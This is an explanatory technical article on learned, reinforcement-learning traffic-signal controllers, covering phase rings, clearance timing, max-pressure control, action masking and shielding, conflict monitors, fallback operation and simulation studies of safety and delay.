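# Learned traffic-signal controllers: safety and reliability with noisy sensors, partly connected traffic and emergency vehicles

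## How traffic signals are controlled and where a learned policy fits

A traffic signal makes streams of traffic that cannot safely cross a junction at once take turns. Ordinarily a small computer in a roadside cabinet, the signal controller, does this using rules and settings chosen by a traffic engineer. A learned traffic-signal controller leaves some of those decisions to a trained program, which chooses which movements get green next and for how long. Developers usually train the program by reinforcement learning, in which it runs a simulated junction over thousands of episodes and shifts towards the choices that earned a higher score. The score normally reflects delay or queues and often leaves out collisions, so the older fixed timings around the program still matter a great deal.

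### One cycle at a four-way junction

A phase is a movement, or a set of compatible movements that receive green together. The University of Idaho's *Traffic Signal Systems Operations and Design*, written for students, describes the North American numbering, in which even numbers are through movements and odd numbers are left turns. Where a main road crosses a side street, phases 2 and 6 are the main road's through movements, and 1 and 5 are its left turns. Phases 4 and 8 are the side street's through movements, and 3 and 7 are its left turns. Right turns normally go with the through traffic beside them.

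Phase 1, a left turn from the main road, cuts across the oncoming traffic of phase 2 and conflicts with every phase on the side street, so it can run only alongside phase 5 or 6. The ring-and-barrier structure uses such conflicts to set which phases can run together and in what order. Ring 1 holds phases 1 to 4 and ring 2 holds phases 5 to 8. Phases in the same ring run one after another, while phases in different rings may run together if they serve the same street. A barrier separates the phases of the two streets, and both rings must cross it at the same moment. That leaves eight legal pairs. On the main road, either of phases 1 and 2 can run with either of 5 and 6, and on the side street, either of 3 and 4 can run with either of 7 and 8. The pair 4+8, for example, gives green to both through movements of the side street.

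The two rings can change phases at different times between barriers, but they must cross each barrier together. In one of the University of Idaho's worked examples, phase 1 needs 15 seconds, phase 5 needs 10, and phases 2 and 6 need 25 each, so ring 1 takes 40 seconds and ring 2 takes 35. Phase 6 therefore stays green for five seconds longer than its traffic requires.

In this example, phase 2 serves a main road with a 40 mph limit. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), an American handbook for practitioners, gives a typical minimum green, the shortest time the phase must stay green once it starts, of 7 to 15 seconds for such a road. If the engineer picks 10 seconds, vehicles can extend the green after that. Each vehicle that leaves the detector starts a short timer, typically 2 to 3 seconds, and the next vehicle restarts it. The green ends once the timer has run out, the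 minimum green has passed and somebody is waiting on a conflicting phase. If the traffic never leaves a long enough gap, the phase ends at a maximum green of perhaps 40 to 60 seconds.

Then comes the clearance interval, which consists of the yellow and the all-red time. The yellow must be long enough that no driver finds it impossible both to stop and to enter before the red. On a level road the usual formula is

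yellow = t + v / 2a

with a reaction time t of 1 second and a braking rate a of 10 feet per second squared. At 40 mph, which is 58.8 feet per second, that gives 3.9 seconds. The all-red time lets the last vehicle get clear. For a junction 70 feet wide at this speed the National Academies list 0.5 seconds, having already taken off one second because drivers who face a new green need about that long to enter. So 4.4 seconds pass before a conflicting phase can start. Engineers do not agree on how much good the all-red part does. A long-term study for the Minnesota Department of Transportation found fewer crashes for about a year after its introduction and no lasting reduction.

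Coordinated systems also set points in the cycle at which a phase must end regardless of demand, so that neighbouring signals stay synchronised. Even these points cannot override the clearance times, according to the glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual*.

### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Fixed-time control uses green times that an engineer calculated in advance from past traffic counts, often with different plans for different hours. It needs no detectors, so detector failures do not affect it. Every green starts and ends predictably, which makes it easy to coordinate with the next signal and suits downtown grids with steady traffic. However, according to the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, a now superseded handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration, a fixed plan cannot compensate for unplanned changes in traffic and tends to waste time at isolated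 junctions where vehicles arrive at random.

Actuated control is the cycle described above, in which detectors extend or end a green by fixed rules. Semi-actuated junctions have detectors only on the minor movements and keep the main road green by default. Fully actuated junctions have detectors on every approach and can skip a phase when nobody is waiting for it. The FHWA judged full actuation the best way to run an isolated junction. It costs more to install and maintain, and it may stop a larger share of vehicles because it does not hold a green for a platoon approaching from the previous signal.

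Adaptive control continually recalculates the signal timings themselves. SCOOT and SCATS, two widely deployed systems, use detector data from across a network to adjust cycle lengths, shares of green and the offsets between neighbouring signals. Other systems optimize timings for predicted arrivals. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes the known weaknesses of such systems: the communication load grows with the network, a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area, and forecasts of demand and turning become less accurate the further ahead they reach. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* advises considering adaptive systems only after exhausting what traditional ones can do. Traditional control ran the vast majority of signals when the manual was published.

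A learned controller belongs to the adaptive family, but the fair comparison is with actuated control. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) criticize many studies for using only a fixed-time plan as the benchmark, although agencies actually run actuated control. Beating a fixed plan may show only that detectors are useful, because the plan receives no information about current traffic. Actuated control already has detectors, so beating it is evidence that the learned decisions add something beyond a gap timer.

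Kwesiga and colleagues compared their learned controller with an optimized actuated controller and found that it cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the movement. However, they simulated a hypothetical junction with no right turns and used the default driver behaviour of the traffic simulator SUMO. The learned controller also received a count of the vehicles in every lane, which is more than an ordinary actuated controller uses, so some of the gain may come from better information rather than better decisions.

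### What the policy observes, chooses and earns

Reinforcement learning treats the junction as a Markov decision process. At each step the program receives a state s, picks an action a, and the traffic moves on to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on both. The program then receives a number, the reward r. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training aims at the highest total reward over time, because a choice that looks good now can cause a jam a minute later. The usual way to write this is the value of taking action a in state s:

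Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. In each state, the best policy picks the action with the highest Q.

Researchers have applied this scheme in many ways. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to deployment, cites a survey of 26 years of work in which queue length was the most common component of the state, at 38 percent, ahead of the current phase at 11 percent and the number of vehicles at 10 percent. Kwesiga and colleagues use the number of vehicles in each lane and the time since each current green began. Their junction has ten approach lanes and eight phases, so the observation is a list of eighteen numbers.

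Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) distinguish three action designs in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*. With phase selection, the policy chooses the next compatible pair, in any order. With phase switch, the order is fixed and the policy outputs 0 to stay or 1 to move on. With phase duration, the order is also fixed, and the policy outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the software scales to a green time between the minimum and maximum. Kwesiga and colleagues use phase selection over the eight legal pairs. Before each choice, their software removes the pairs that the timing rules forbid at that moment, which is called action masking.

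Their reward is

r = − Σ (d_v / 300)

where d_v is the delay in seconds of vehicle v, the sum runs over all vehicles on the approaches, and 300 seconds is the longest delay they expect. Less delay means a reward closer to zero.

In a hypothetical step, phases 2 and 6 have been green for 20 seconds and their lanes are now empty. Two vehicles wait in each left-turn lane of the main road, each delayed 15 seconds so far. Six vehicles wait in each of the side street's two through lanes, each delayed 35 seconds so far. The total delay is 4 × 15 + 12 × 35 = 480 seconds, so the reward is −1.6.

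If the policy keeps the present green for ten more seconds and no new vehicles arrive, all sixteen vehicles wait another ten seconds and the reward falls to −2.13. If it switches to 4+8, the clearance interval takes the first 4.4 seconds. A handbook rule of thumb is that a queue of n vehicles needs 3 + 2n seconds of green, so one vehicle per lane gets through in the remaining time and the reward is −1.83, only slightly better. Ten seconds later, the side street is empty and the reward after switching is −0.47, compared with −2.67 if the policy keeps the green. Most of the benefit of switching comes after the delay it causes, so training has to account for rewards beyond the next step.

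The choice of reward also determines which drivers a policy neglects. Under the delay formula, a lone car on a side street counts for more the longer it waits. After 150 seconds, it counts as much as ten cars that have lost 15 seconds each. Under queue length, the most common basis for the reward in the survey (30 percent), the same car counts as one car however long it waits, so a policy can score well while leaving that driver at a red light for a very long time.

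In a real signal cabinet, the policy sends commands to a controller, which operates the lamps. When Zhang and colleagues connected a common commercial signal controller to simulated traffic, the controller still inserted the yellow and all-red time after each command from the policy. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators let any phase follow any other, whereas real signal programs forbid many switches through minimum greens, clearance times and fixed sequences. A policy trained without those limits has learned to rely on switches that a real controller will not allow.

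### Max-pressure control

Learned controllers have another common rival, and this one needs no training. Max-pressure control began in 1992 as a way to schedule radio networks, and about twenty years later two groups independently adapted it to road junctions. At each update the controller gives every movement a weight, which is the queue that wants to make the movement minus the queue on the road it leads into:

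w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) · x(m, p)

Here x(l, m) is the number of vehicles waiting to go from road l to road m, and r(m, p) is the share of vehicles on m that go on to road p. The pressure of a phase is the sum of the weights of its movements, each multiplied by the rate at which that movement can discharge. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green.

In the invented junction, each movement discharges five vehicles in ten seconds. Six vehicles wait on the side street in one direction. On the road ahead of them, four vehicles wait to go straight on and one to turn left, and 70 percent of the traffic there goes straight and 20 percent left. The weight is therefore 6 − (0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 3. In the other direction the road ahead is empty, so the weight is 6. The side street's pair of movements, 4+8, has a pressure of (3 + 6) × 5 = 45. The left turns from the main road, with two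 vehicles each and empty roads ahead, have a pressure of (2 + 2) × 5 = 20, so the side street gets the green. If the roads beyond the side street filled until both downstream terms reached 5, its pressure would drop to 10 and the left turns would go first, because there is little point in releasing traffic into a road that cannot take it.

A theorem guarantees that max-pressure control keeps the long-run average queue finite for every feasible demand, meaning any demand for which some mix of legal signal settings can serve every movement faster than its vehicles arrive. The proof measures congestion by the sum of the squared queues. Under max-pressure, the expected change in that sum over one step is at most k − ε|X|, where |X| is the size of the queues and k and ε are positive constants. This bound is negative when queues are long, so congestion tends to shrink. Summing the bound over many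 steps and dividing by the number of steps shows that the long-run average of |X| is at most k/ε.

That result is strong, but it applies to a simplified road. The model gives every turning movement its own queue, takes the turning shares as fixed and known, and moves vehicles from one queue to the next with no travel time. Its queues also take up no space, so a full road can never block the junction behind it. The radio version also has nothing like the 4.4 seconds lost here at each change of phase. For real networks, Al Asif and colleagues write, researchers typically check stability by simulating a limited number of demand scenarios. They also report a field trial in which a version of max-pressure based on travel times cut travel time by 4 percent against optimized fixed-time control, a modest gain over the easier benchmark. Still, a learned policy normally has no such theorem, and anyone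 who can count queues and estimate turning shares can run max-pressure without a training phase, so a learned controller that cannot beat it has little to recommend it.

### Acting on a reading

The explanation so far applies when the program receives the true state of the traffic, but at a real junction it receives sensor readings. Al Rafi and colleagues write the observation as o = h(s), where s is the state and h is a function that loses information. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

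Suppose a camera covers the last 50 metres before the stop line, which is room for six or seven cars. A queue of seven and a queue of twenty then produce the same count, so a policy that chooses an action from the current reading alone must treat them alike, however well it was trained. Similarly, a dead detector that reports zero looks the same as an empty lane. The textbook remedy is to keep a belief state, a probability for each possible true state, and update it as readings come in. This takes a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues found that the simpler formulation, which assumes the controller can observe the full state, still dominated the field.

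Max-pressure control has the same weakness because its queue lengths also come from sensors. Actuated control needs less from its detectors, only whether a vehicle is present. It also has a crude defence against broken detectors, which usually place a constant call. The maximum green still ends the phase if someone is waiting for another one, so the junction wastes time, but the engineer's choice of maximum green limits how much.

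### Two kinds of failure

A traffic signal can fail by showing an unsafe display or by giving poor service, and much of the confusion about learned controllers comes from mixing up the two. A display is unsafe when it gives green to conflicting movements or cuts a clearance interval short. Service is poor when the display is always legal but drivers wait far too long, a side street goes unserved, queues block the junction, or an ambulance gets its green too late.

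The names describe how a failure happens, not how much harm it does, so a late green for an ambulance counts as poor service even though it may lead to a death. Some failures are hard to classify. For example, a green shorter than its minimum shows no conflicting signals, but the National Academies associate it with rear-end crashes.

Unsafe displays and poor service need different defences. A fixed list of rules can completely define an unsafe display, and the malfunction management unit, a separate piece of hardware in the cabinet, monitors the lamp outputs for one. But the list has to be correct. Zhang and colleagues encode the conflicts between phases as a table in which a 1 is supposed to mark a conflict, but their printed table has 1s at exactly the eight compatible pairs. No comparable list exists for poor service, which is a matter of degree and depends on the traffic and the sensor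 readings.

In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no learned controller that had been deployed, and they named four obstacles. One is complying with standards such as minimum green and auditing what a trained program will do, which mostly concerns unsafe displays. The other three, uncertain detection, unreliable communication between junctions and the mix of road users, mainly threaten service. Most of the simulations they reviewed assumed cars of one size with one free-flow speed, and a policy trained only on such traffic has never been rewarded for giving an ambulance a quick green.

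## Fixed safety rules between the learned policy and the lights

A learned policy's choice passes through software that limits the options, then through the signal controller with its stored timings, before it reaches the lamps. A separate monitor checks the voltage on the lamp wires. People wrote the safety rules in these layers by hand, and training does not change them. Because of these rules, a badly trained policy is not necessarily dangerous, though they cover less than one might expect.

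In the invented junction, the main road's through movements, phases 2 and 6, have green. The policy selects the side street's through movements, phases 4 and 8, for the next green.

### Removing forbidden choices

A policy like the one Kwesiga and colleagues trained gives each of the eight legal pairs a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

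Here z(i) is the score of pair i, and the sum is over all pairs. Suppose phase 2 has been green for 20 seconds, but phase 6 started only 6 seconds ago and has a minimum green of 10 seconds. Phase 6 cannot end yet, so only 2+6 and 1+6 are available. Suppose also that 4+8 scores 3, 2+6 scores 1 and the other six pairs score 0. Without masking, the policy picks 4+8 with a probability of 70 percent. Action masking replaces the scores of the six forbidden pairs with very large negative numbers, as Kwesiga and colleagues do, so their probabilities fall to almost zero. The policy then picks 2+6 with a probability of 73 percent and 1+6 with a probability of 27 percent.

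With masking, the software never issues the forbidden request, so there is no violation to deal with afterwards. Masking also tends to speed up training because the policy has fewer options to explore, according to *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024). However, the mask is ordinary software and needs an up-to-date copy of the signal's state. If that copy lags by a few seconds, the mask may remove a legal pair or let an illegal one through. It also does not check whether the remaining choices are sensible.

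A second check of the request itself catches some of these errors. It uses a table with one row and one column for each phase, where a 1 means that the two phases may run together.

| Phase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
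| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the request is for 4+8, the software looks up row 4, column 8, finds a 1 and passes the request on. If a bug produced a request for 4+6, which would send side-street traffic across the main road's through traffic, the software would find a 0 in row 4, column 6, reject the request and keep the current green.

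Eight phases form 28 pairs, of which 8 are compatible and 20 conflict. An engineer can test all 28 before installation, but cannot test every traffic state the policy might meet. Testing the pairs matters because software that reversed the meaning of the 1s, as Zhang and colleagues' description mistakenly does, would block all 8 compatible pairs and allow the 20 that conflict.

The table doesn't account for time, so it accepts 4+8 whether phase 6 has been green for two seconds or two minutes. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a rule to their software that drops any new request made while the controller is still changing phases, which took about 5.2 seconds on their equipment. The policy has to repeat any dropped request.

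### The controller's own timing rules

The request for 4+8 reaches the signal controller as a call, a demand for service on those phases. The controller uses values that a technician has stored in it. The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) has published requirements for version 4 of NTCIP 1202, the American communication standard for signal controllers. These give each phase a minimum green between 0 and 255 seconds, yellow and red clearance times between 0 and 25.5 seconds, and a list of the phases that may run alongside it.

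If the policy calls phases 4 and 8 while phase 6 still has four seconds of minimum green to run, the controller holds the call until that time has passed. It then shows 3.9 seconds of yellow and 0.5 seconds of all-red before turning phases 4 and 8 green. The policy cannot shorten any of these intervals, because its request contains only phase numbers.

The controller cannot check whether its stored values suit the junction. It accepts zero for the yellow, and if a technician types 0.9 seconds instead of 3.9, every yellow will be too short. NTCIP 1202 also lets a management computer change these values over the network. An agency that connects a policy's computer to the controller should therefore restrict that computer to phase requests. Otherwise a software error on it could change the rules meant to limit the effects of such errors.

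The maximum green does not always protect a neglected side street. Under the ITE requirements, the maximum timer runs down only when a conflicting phase has a call. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, only the policy's software placed calls, so if the policy ignored a side street, the controller could leave the main road green indefinitely. An agency can prevent this by letting the street detectors keep placing calls, or by setting a minimum recall, a standing call for at least the minimum green on a phase whether or not anyone is waiting. Neither remedy works if the policy can also command the controller to hold the present green.

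### The malfunction management unit

The controller's outputs go to load switches, which put power on the wires to the lamps. *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) describes the malfunction management unit, or conflict monitor, as the part of the cabinet that monitors the controller and the cabinet's other equipment. This unit takes no instructions from the policy. *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, EDI's manual for a small monitor of this kind, specifies that the device detects conflicts at the field terminals, where the lamp wires leave the cabinet.

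Measuring at the terminals catches faults that no check on the request can catch. For example, a load switch can stick and keep phase 2 green after the controller has commanded red. The request was legal and the controller's commands were correct, but the terminals carry two conflicting greens.

ITS International's *EDI launches new MMU2 SmartMonitor series* lists the faults that a more recent unit detects: conflicts, an approach that should be showing red and is not, two colours showing together on one approach, a yellow that is too short, and a yellow and all-red that are too short in total. The monitor also checks the cabinet's supply voltages. In cabinets built to the newer NEMA TS 2 specification, the controller and the monitor regularly exchange data and check each other, according to GlobalSpec's summary. When the monitor finds a fault, a relay disconnects the controller from the lamps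 and the signal starts to flash.

The yellow check only enforces a minimum, which EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* gives as 2.7 seconds. The main road in the example needs 3.9 seconds, but if the stored value were 3.0 by mistake, the monitor would accept it. At 40 mph a driver needs 232 feet to stop and covers 176 feet in 3 seconds. Drivers between 176 and 232 feet from the line when the yellow begins could neither stop in time nor reach the line before the red, and no layer of the system would report a fault. Technicians also switch this check on separately for each channel, so they can leave it off by mistake.

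ITS International's list of the monitor's checks does not include a minimum green time, so a two-second green would not trip the monitor. Only the software and the controller could prevent one.

### Shields and penalties

Masking is one form of a more general technique called shielding. A shield is a rule that assigns to every state s a set ∇(s) of permitted actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the resulting behaviour in two parts. If the policy's choice π(s) is in ∇(s), the system carries it out unchanged. If not, the system substitutes a permitted action, and with Q-learning the natural substitute is the one with the highest value:

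a = the action in ∇(s) with the largest Q(s, a)

If the policy values 4+8 at −5, 2+6 at −6 and 1+6 at −9, and 4+8 is forbidden at that moment, the shield carries out 2+6, the allowed action with the next-highest value. For a policy that always takes its highest-valued action, a mask would give the same result. A mask needs access to the policy's scores, but a shield can also sit outside a vendor's closed program and fall back on a fixed substitute, such as keeping the current green.

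If the policy keeps learning under a shield, the program must record the action the junction ran. When the policy proposes 4+8 and the junction runs 2+6, the program should credit the resulting delay to 2+6. Crediting it to 4+8 would teach the policy false values for an action that never happened, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, advises learning from the executed action. In the original version of shielding, as *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) summarizes it, the program also signals to the policy that it broke a rule.

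A shield must also look ahead. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* requires that every permitted action lead to a state in which some permitted action remains. Checking only the present moment does not ensure this. Suppose the phases run in fixed order and phase 2 has a maximum green of 40 seconds. At second 38, the policy asks to end phase 5 and start phase 6, which no rule yet forbids. But phase 6 starts after 4.4 seconds of clearance and must then run for 10, and both rings have to cross the barrier together, so phase 2 cannot end before second 52.4. The controller must then break either the maximum of phase 2 or the minimum of phase 6. A shield that looked ahead would have refused to start phase 6 from about second 26 onwards.

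The alternative is to leave every action available and subtract points for the bad ones, but a violation can then raise the total reward if it saves enough delay. With the reward described earlier, which divides delay by 300, saving ten seconds for each of 16 waiting vehicles is worth 0.53 points, so a penalty of 1 outweighs it. With 100 vehicles waiting, the same ten seconds are worth 3.33 points, and the penalty no longer deters the violation. A larger penalty raises the delay saving needed to outweigh it, but the policy also has to commit violations in training to learn how large the penalty is.

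Penalties suit problems where some trade-off is acceptable, such as whether to let drivers turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic. A rule that forbade these turns everywhere would waste a lot of green time. No trade-off is acceptable for conflicting greens, so a fixed rule is better there.

### SafeLight

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches at junctions with such left turns, which engineers call permitted. Its safety module applies guidelines from the FHWA's signal timing manual. One of them forbids the permitted turn if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic, the speed that 15 percent of drivers exceed, is above 45 mph. *SafeLight* connected the module to a learned controller in several ways.

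In the first version, the module acts as a shield and turns the left-turn signal red when the policy's choice breaks a guideline. A second version adds a term to the training error that pulls the policy towards the safe choice. A third changes the reward:

r′ = r + λ · D

where D measures the distance between the policy's current preferences and the ones the guidelines call for, and λ is a weight, which has to be negative if D is to work as a penalty. They also tried giving the policy the module's output as an extra input, which brought no noticeable gain.

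Simulated drivers in SUMO normally avoid each other, so the researchers raised the probability that a driver ignores vehicles already in the junction. The collision counts come from this stress test, so they are useful for comparing controllers but do not predict crashes on a street. The action filter cut collisions by 94 percent at an invented junction and by 86 percent at a model of a real one in Cologne, compared with the same learned controller without a safety module. The reward version cut them by 99 percent at the invented junction. Without a safety module, the learned controller had more collisions than a fixed-time plan in every setting.

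In a further test, Du and colleagues started from a different learning method and averaged ten runs.

| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety module | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Learned, action filter | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| Learned, safety term in training error | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| Learned, safety term in reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Earlier method, weighted rewards | 20.02 | 0.8 |
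| Earlier method, weighted values | 25.47 | 7.3 |
| Fixed-time plan | 27.38 | 7.0 |

With the filter, delay was 55 percent higher than under the unprotected policy but still 39 percent lower than under the fixed-time plan. Part of the unprotected policy's reduction in delay therefore came from dangerous left turns, but the filtered policy kept most of that reduction. The table doesn't include an actuated controller, which would have been harder to beat than the fixed-time plan.

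The difference between 0.2 and 0.0 collisions per run means little. An average of 0.2 over ten runs is two collisions, and ten runs with no collisions are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per run. The reward version looks as safe as the filter here, but with the filter we know in advance which displays it will never allow.

Du and colleagues expected the filter to prevent every collision, and they found that those that remained all involved a yellow light. In one case, a left-turning driver entered on green while an oncoming driver came through on yellow. In another, a driver entered on yellow and was still in the junction after the light turned red. The filter had no rules for yellow and all-red times, and the researchers suggested them as a possible extension.

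SafeLight also differs from the table of compatible phases in that, like any safety rule that uses traffic readings, it is vulnerable to sensor faults. The table works even when every detector in the cabinet is dead, but the SafeLight module needs accurate readings of oncoming traffic. If a radar misses a fast oncoming car, the module permits the turn. The simulation assumed accurate detection.

Later research has mostly measured risk and included it in what the controller optimizes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023) summarizes a study of learned controllers that optimized crash risk directly. In simulations of two junctions in British Columbia, with half the vehicles connected, predicted collision risk fell by 43 to 45 percent. *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model* (Chan,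 Nassir and colleagues, 2025) expresses the risk as a sum of money. Its model, trained on simulated traffic at a junction in Melbourne, predicts the danger of the next signal stage from the demand and the choice and length of phases. The prediction combines the probability of a crash with its severity, so the controller can weigh it against the value of drivers' lost time.

Chan and colleagues' case study suggests that longer protected turning phases reduce risk, but that too much protection wastes green time and adds to congestion. They say that many learned controllers still leave safety out entirely or treat it only as a threshold. Their own method uses a penalty, and they justify its size well. A controller can use it to judge when a permitted turn is worth the risk, but the penalty cannot replace the conflict table, because in a long enough queue the time saved will outweigh any finite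 penalty.

### Free phase order or a fixed cycle

Masks and conflict tables allow any of the eight pairs to follow any other, after the proper clearance. Some engineers want a stricter rule that fixes the order of the phases and lets the policy set only how long each one lasts.

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *GuideLight*, argue that signals should follow a fixed phase order because a free order looks random to drivers, confuses them and may cause accidents. They add that most signal controllers support only cyclic plans, and that the industry expects cycles to lengthen steadily as traffic grows.

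Their controller runs four phases in a fixed order. At each step it lengthens or shortens each phase by five seconds or leaves it unchanged, and a mask keeps the total cycle length within set limits. It measures only traffic flow, the number of vehicles passing, because few cities can reliably measure anything more. The researchers first trained it to imitate conventional methods, ending with SCATS. On a simulated corridor of ten junctions in Shaoxing, China, it produced queues 9 percent shorter than SCATS did, but its throughput was 1 percent lower.

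That shows a learned controller can work within a fixed cycle. It does not show that a fixed cycle is better, because Jiang and colleagues converted the two free-order methods in their comparison to cyclic operation before testing them. They also present no data on drivers to support the claim about confusion. The claim may well be true, since people do anticipate the next green, but drivers have lived for decades with ordinary actuated signals that skip phases when nobody is waiting.

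The only relevant measurement comes from Du and colleagues, who found that a free phase order generally increased collisions in their simulations. The increase more likely comes from changes in how often the lights switch and when permitted left turns occur than from driver confusion, because simulated drivers have no expectations about the sequence. The hardware argument is also weaker now that Zhang and colleagues have run phase selection in free order on a standard commercial controller.

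The best reason for a fixed order is that it limits waiting. If every phase comes once per cycle and the cycle has a maximum length, nobody waits longer than roughly one maximum cycle for a green. A free order sets no such limit. This also affects SafeLight's filter, which keeps the left turn red as long as oncoming traffic is continuous. Du and colleagues rely on the next protected left-turn phase to clear the queue. A fixed cycle always includes that phase, but under a free order it comes only if the policy chooses it. A fixed order does, however, give green time to movements with little traffic, and it leaves less freedom to jump straight to the phase that an ambulance needs.

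### When something stops answering

If the policy's computer crashes, or the network or a detector fails, the cabinet should switch to a simpler kind of control that works without the failed part.

The ITE requirements include a backup timer in case the computer stops sending commands or the link breaks. An agency chooses which commands reset the timer, and if none of them arrives in time, the controller returns to its own actuated or fixed plan. If commands are sent every 10 seconds and the backup time is 25 seconds, the controller stays under external control after one lost command but returns to its own plan after two in a row. The controller also records when an external control program last delivered data, so staff can check remotely whether the program is still running.

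The timer only detects when commands stop arriving. If the cameras fail but the policy's computer keeps sending commands based on the last image it received, each command resets the timer and the controller keeps carrying them out. Guarding against this requires adding a separate check on the age of the readings.

The lights also need a timing plan to fall back on if the learned policy's commands stop. Zhang and colleagues' software stops sending commands if an expected phase change has not appeared within 10 seconds, and does not resume until another program calls its recovery routine. Their controller had no timing plan of its own, which is fine in a laboratory. At a real junction, an agency that installs a learned policy has to keep the old plan in the controller and keep it up to date, even if it rarely runs.

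Conventional signal equipment already has rules for bad detectors, but a learned policy has no comparable rules unless its developers add them. Ohio DOT's *733 Traffic Signal Controller Material*, a purchasing specification, requires controllers to monitor and log detectors that report vehicles constantly or never. *Traffic Signal Equipment*, another specification, requires the master unit coordinating a group of signals to drop a failed detector from its calculations. If too little usable data remains, the master switches to plans that run by the clock.

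If the monitor finds a fault at the lamps, the signal goes straight to flashing. TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* prescribes flashing red on all approaches after a malfunction, which turns the junction into an all-way stop. Texas also uses flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side street for some purposes, but TxDOT warns that this can confuse drivers who are used to all-red.

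Flashing has dangers of its own. In Florida, FDOT requires signals to go to flash immediately when a malfunction occurs, without a clearance interval. A driver 150 feet from the line at 40 mph then sees green change directly to flashing red, but needs 232 feet to stop. The monitor triggers the flash anyway because the alternative might be two conflicting greens. FDOT advises against planned flashing (for example, at night) at junctions with more than four legs, at junctions where the roads meet at an angle skewed by more than 15 degrees, and at signals that trains preempt. A malfunction puts even these junctions into flash.

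When a signal leaves all-red flash, the federal manual on traffic control devices, which the ITE requirements quote, calls for a steady red and recommends holding it for six seconds before the first green. After a power cut, the controller can also keep the signal in flash for a set time of up to 255 seconds.

A fault in the learned policy should normally switch the signal to actuated or fixed-time control rather than to flashing. Flashing is appropriate when lamps, switches or controllers fail. If it also becomes the usual response to software faults, drivers will face abrupt all-way stops more often than necessary.

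### Harm from legal displays

If the stored settings are right and the equipment works, the policy cannot cause conflicting greens or shorten a clearance interval in normal operation. This holds even if the policy is untrained or every detector is broken, because the rules that prevent these faults don't use traffic readings. For the same reason, the rules can do little about problems that depend on the traffic.

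One such problem is a starved approach, where traffic waits too long for a green light. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) addresses it by limiting how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row the controller may skip a phase or an individual light. Both limits are needed. A controller that never changes phase never skips one, so a skip limit alone would not stop it from holding the same phase green indefinitely.

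A limit on skipped phases and a maximum green time together cap the wait, but the cap can be high. If the controller may skip a phase three times and no green may exceed 60 seconds, up to four other greens can run before the phase's next turn. With five clearance intervals of 4.4 seconds, the wait can reach 262 seconds. The limits also have to be applied as a mask that blocks prohibited actions, because a policy that only learns to respect them may still break them in traffic that was not in its training.

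Frequent switching is another problem. Every change of phase makes some drivers brake, and a driver who brakes hard may be hit from behind. With a 10-second minimum green and 4.4 seconds of clearance, a policy could legally change phase 250 times an hour, while a four-phase plan with a 90-second cycle changes 160 times. Researchers measure the danger through traffic conflicts, or near misses, because crashes are too rare to count. The usual yardstick is the time to collision:

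TTC = d / (v_F − v_L)

where d is the gap between two vehicles, v_F the speed of the one behind and v_L the speed of the one in front. A car doing 15 metres per second that is 20 metres behind one doing 5 has a time to collision of 2 seconds. *Adaptive traffic signal safety and efficiency improvement* (2024) counts anything under 3 seconds as a conflict, so this case would qualify. Under the threshold of 1.5 seconds that other researchers use, it would not, and conflict counts from different studies are therefore not comparable.

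Karbasi, Yang and Razavi (2024), in *Exploring the impact of traffic signal control and connected and automated vehicles*, counted conflicts under a learned controller trained only to reduce waiting. In 90 simulated minutes with human drivers, it produced 817 conflicts, compared with 2,835 under a fixed-time plan. Rear-end conflicts fell by 77 percent, from 2,582 to 592, but conflicts between crossing vehicles fell only from 253 to 225.

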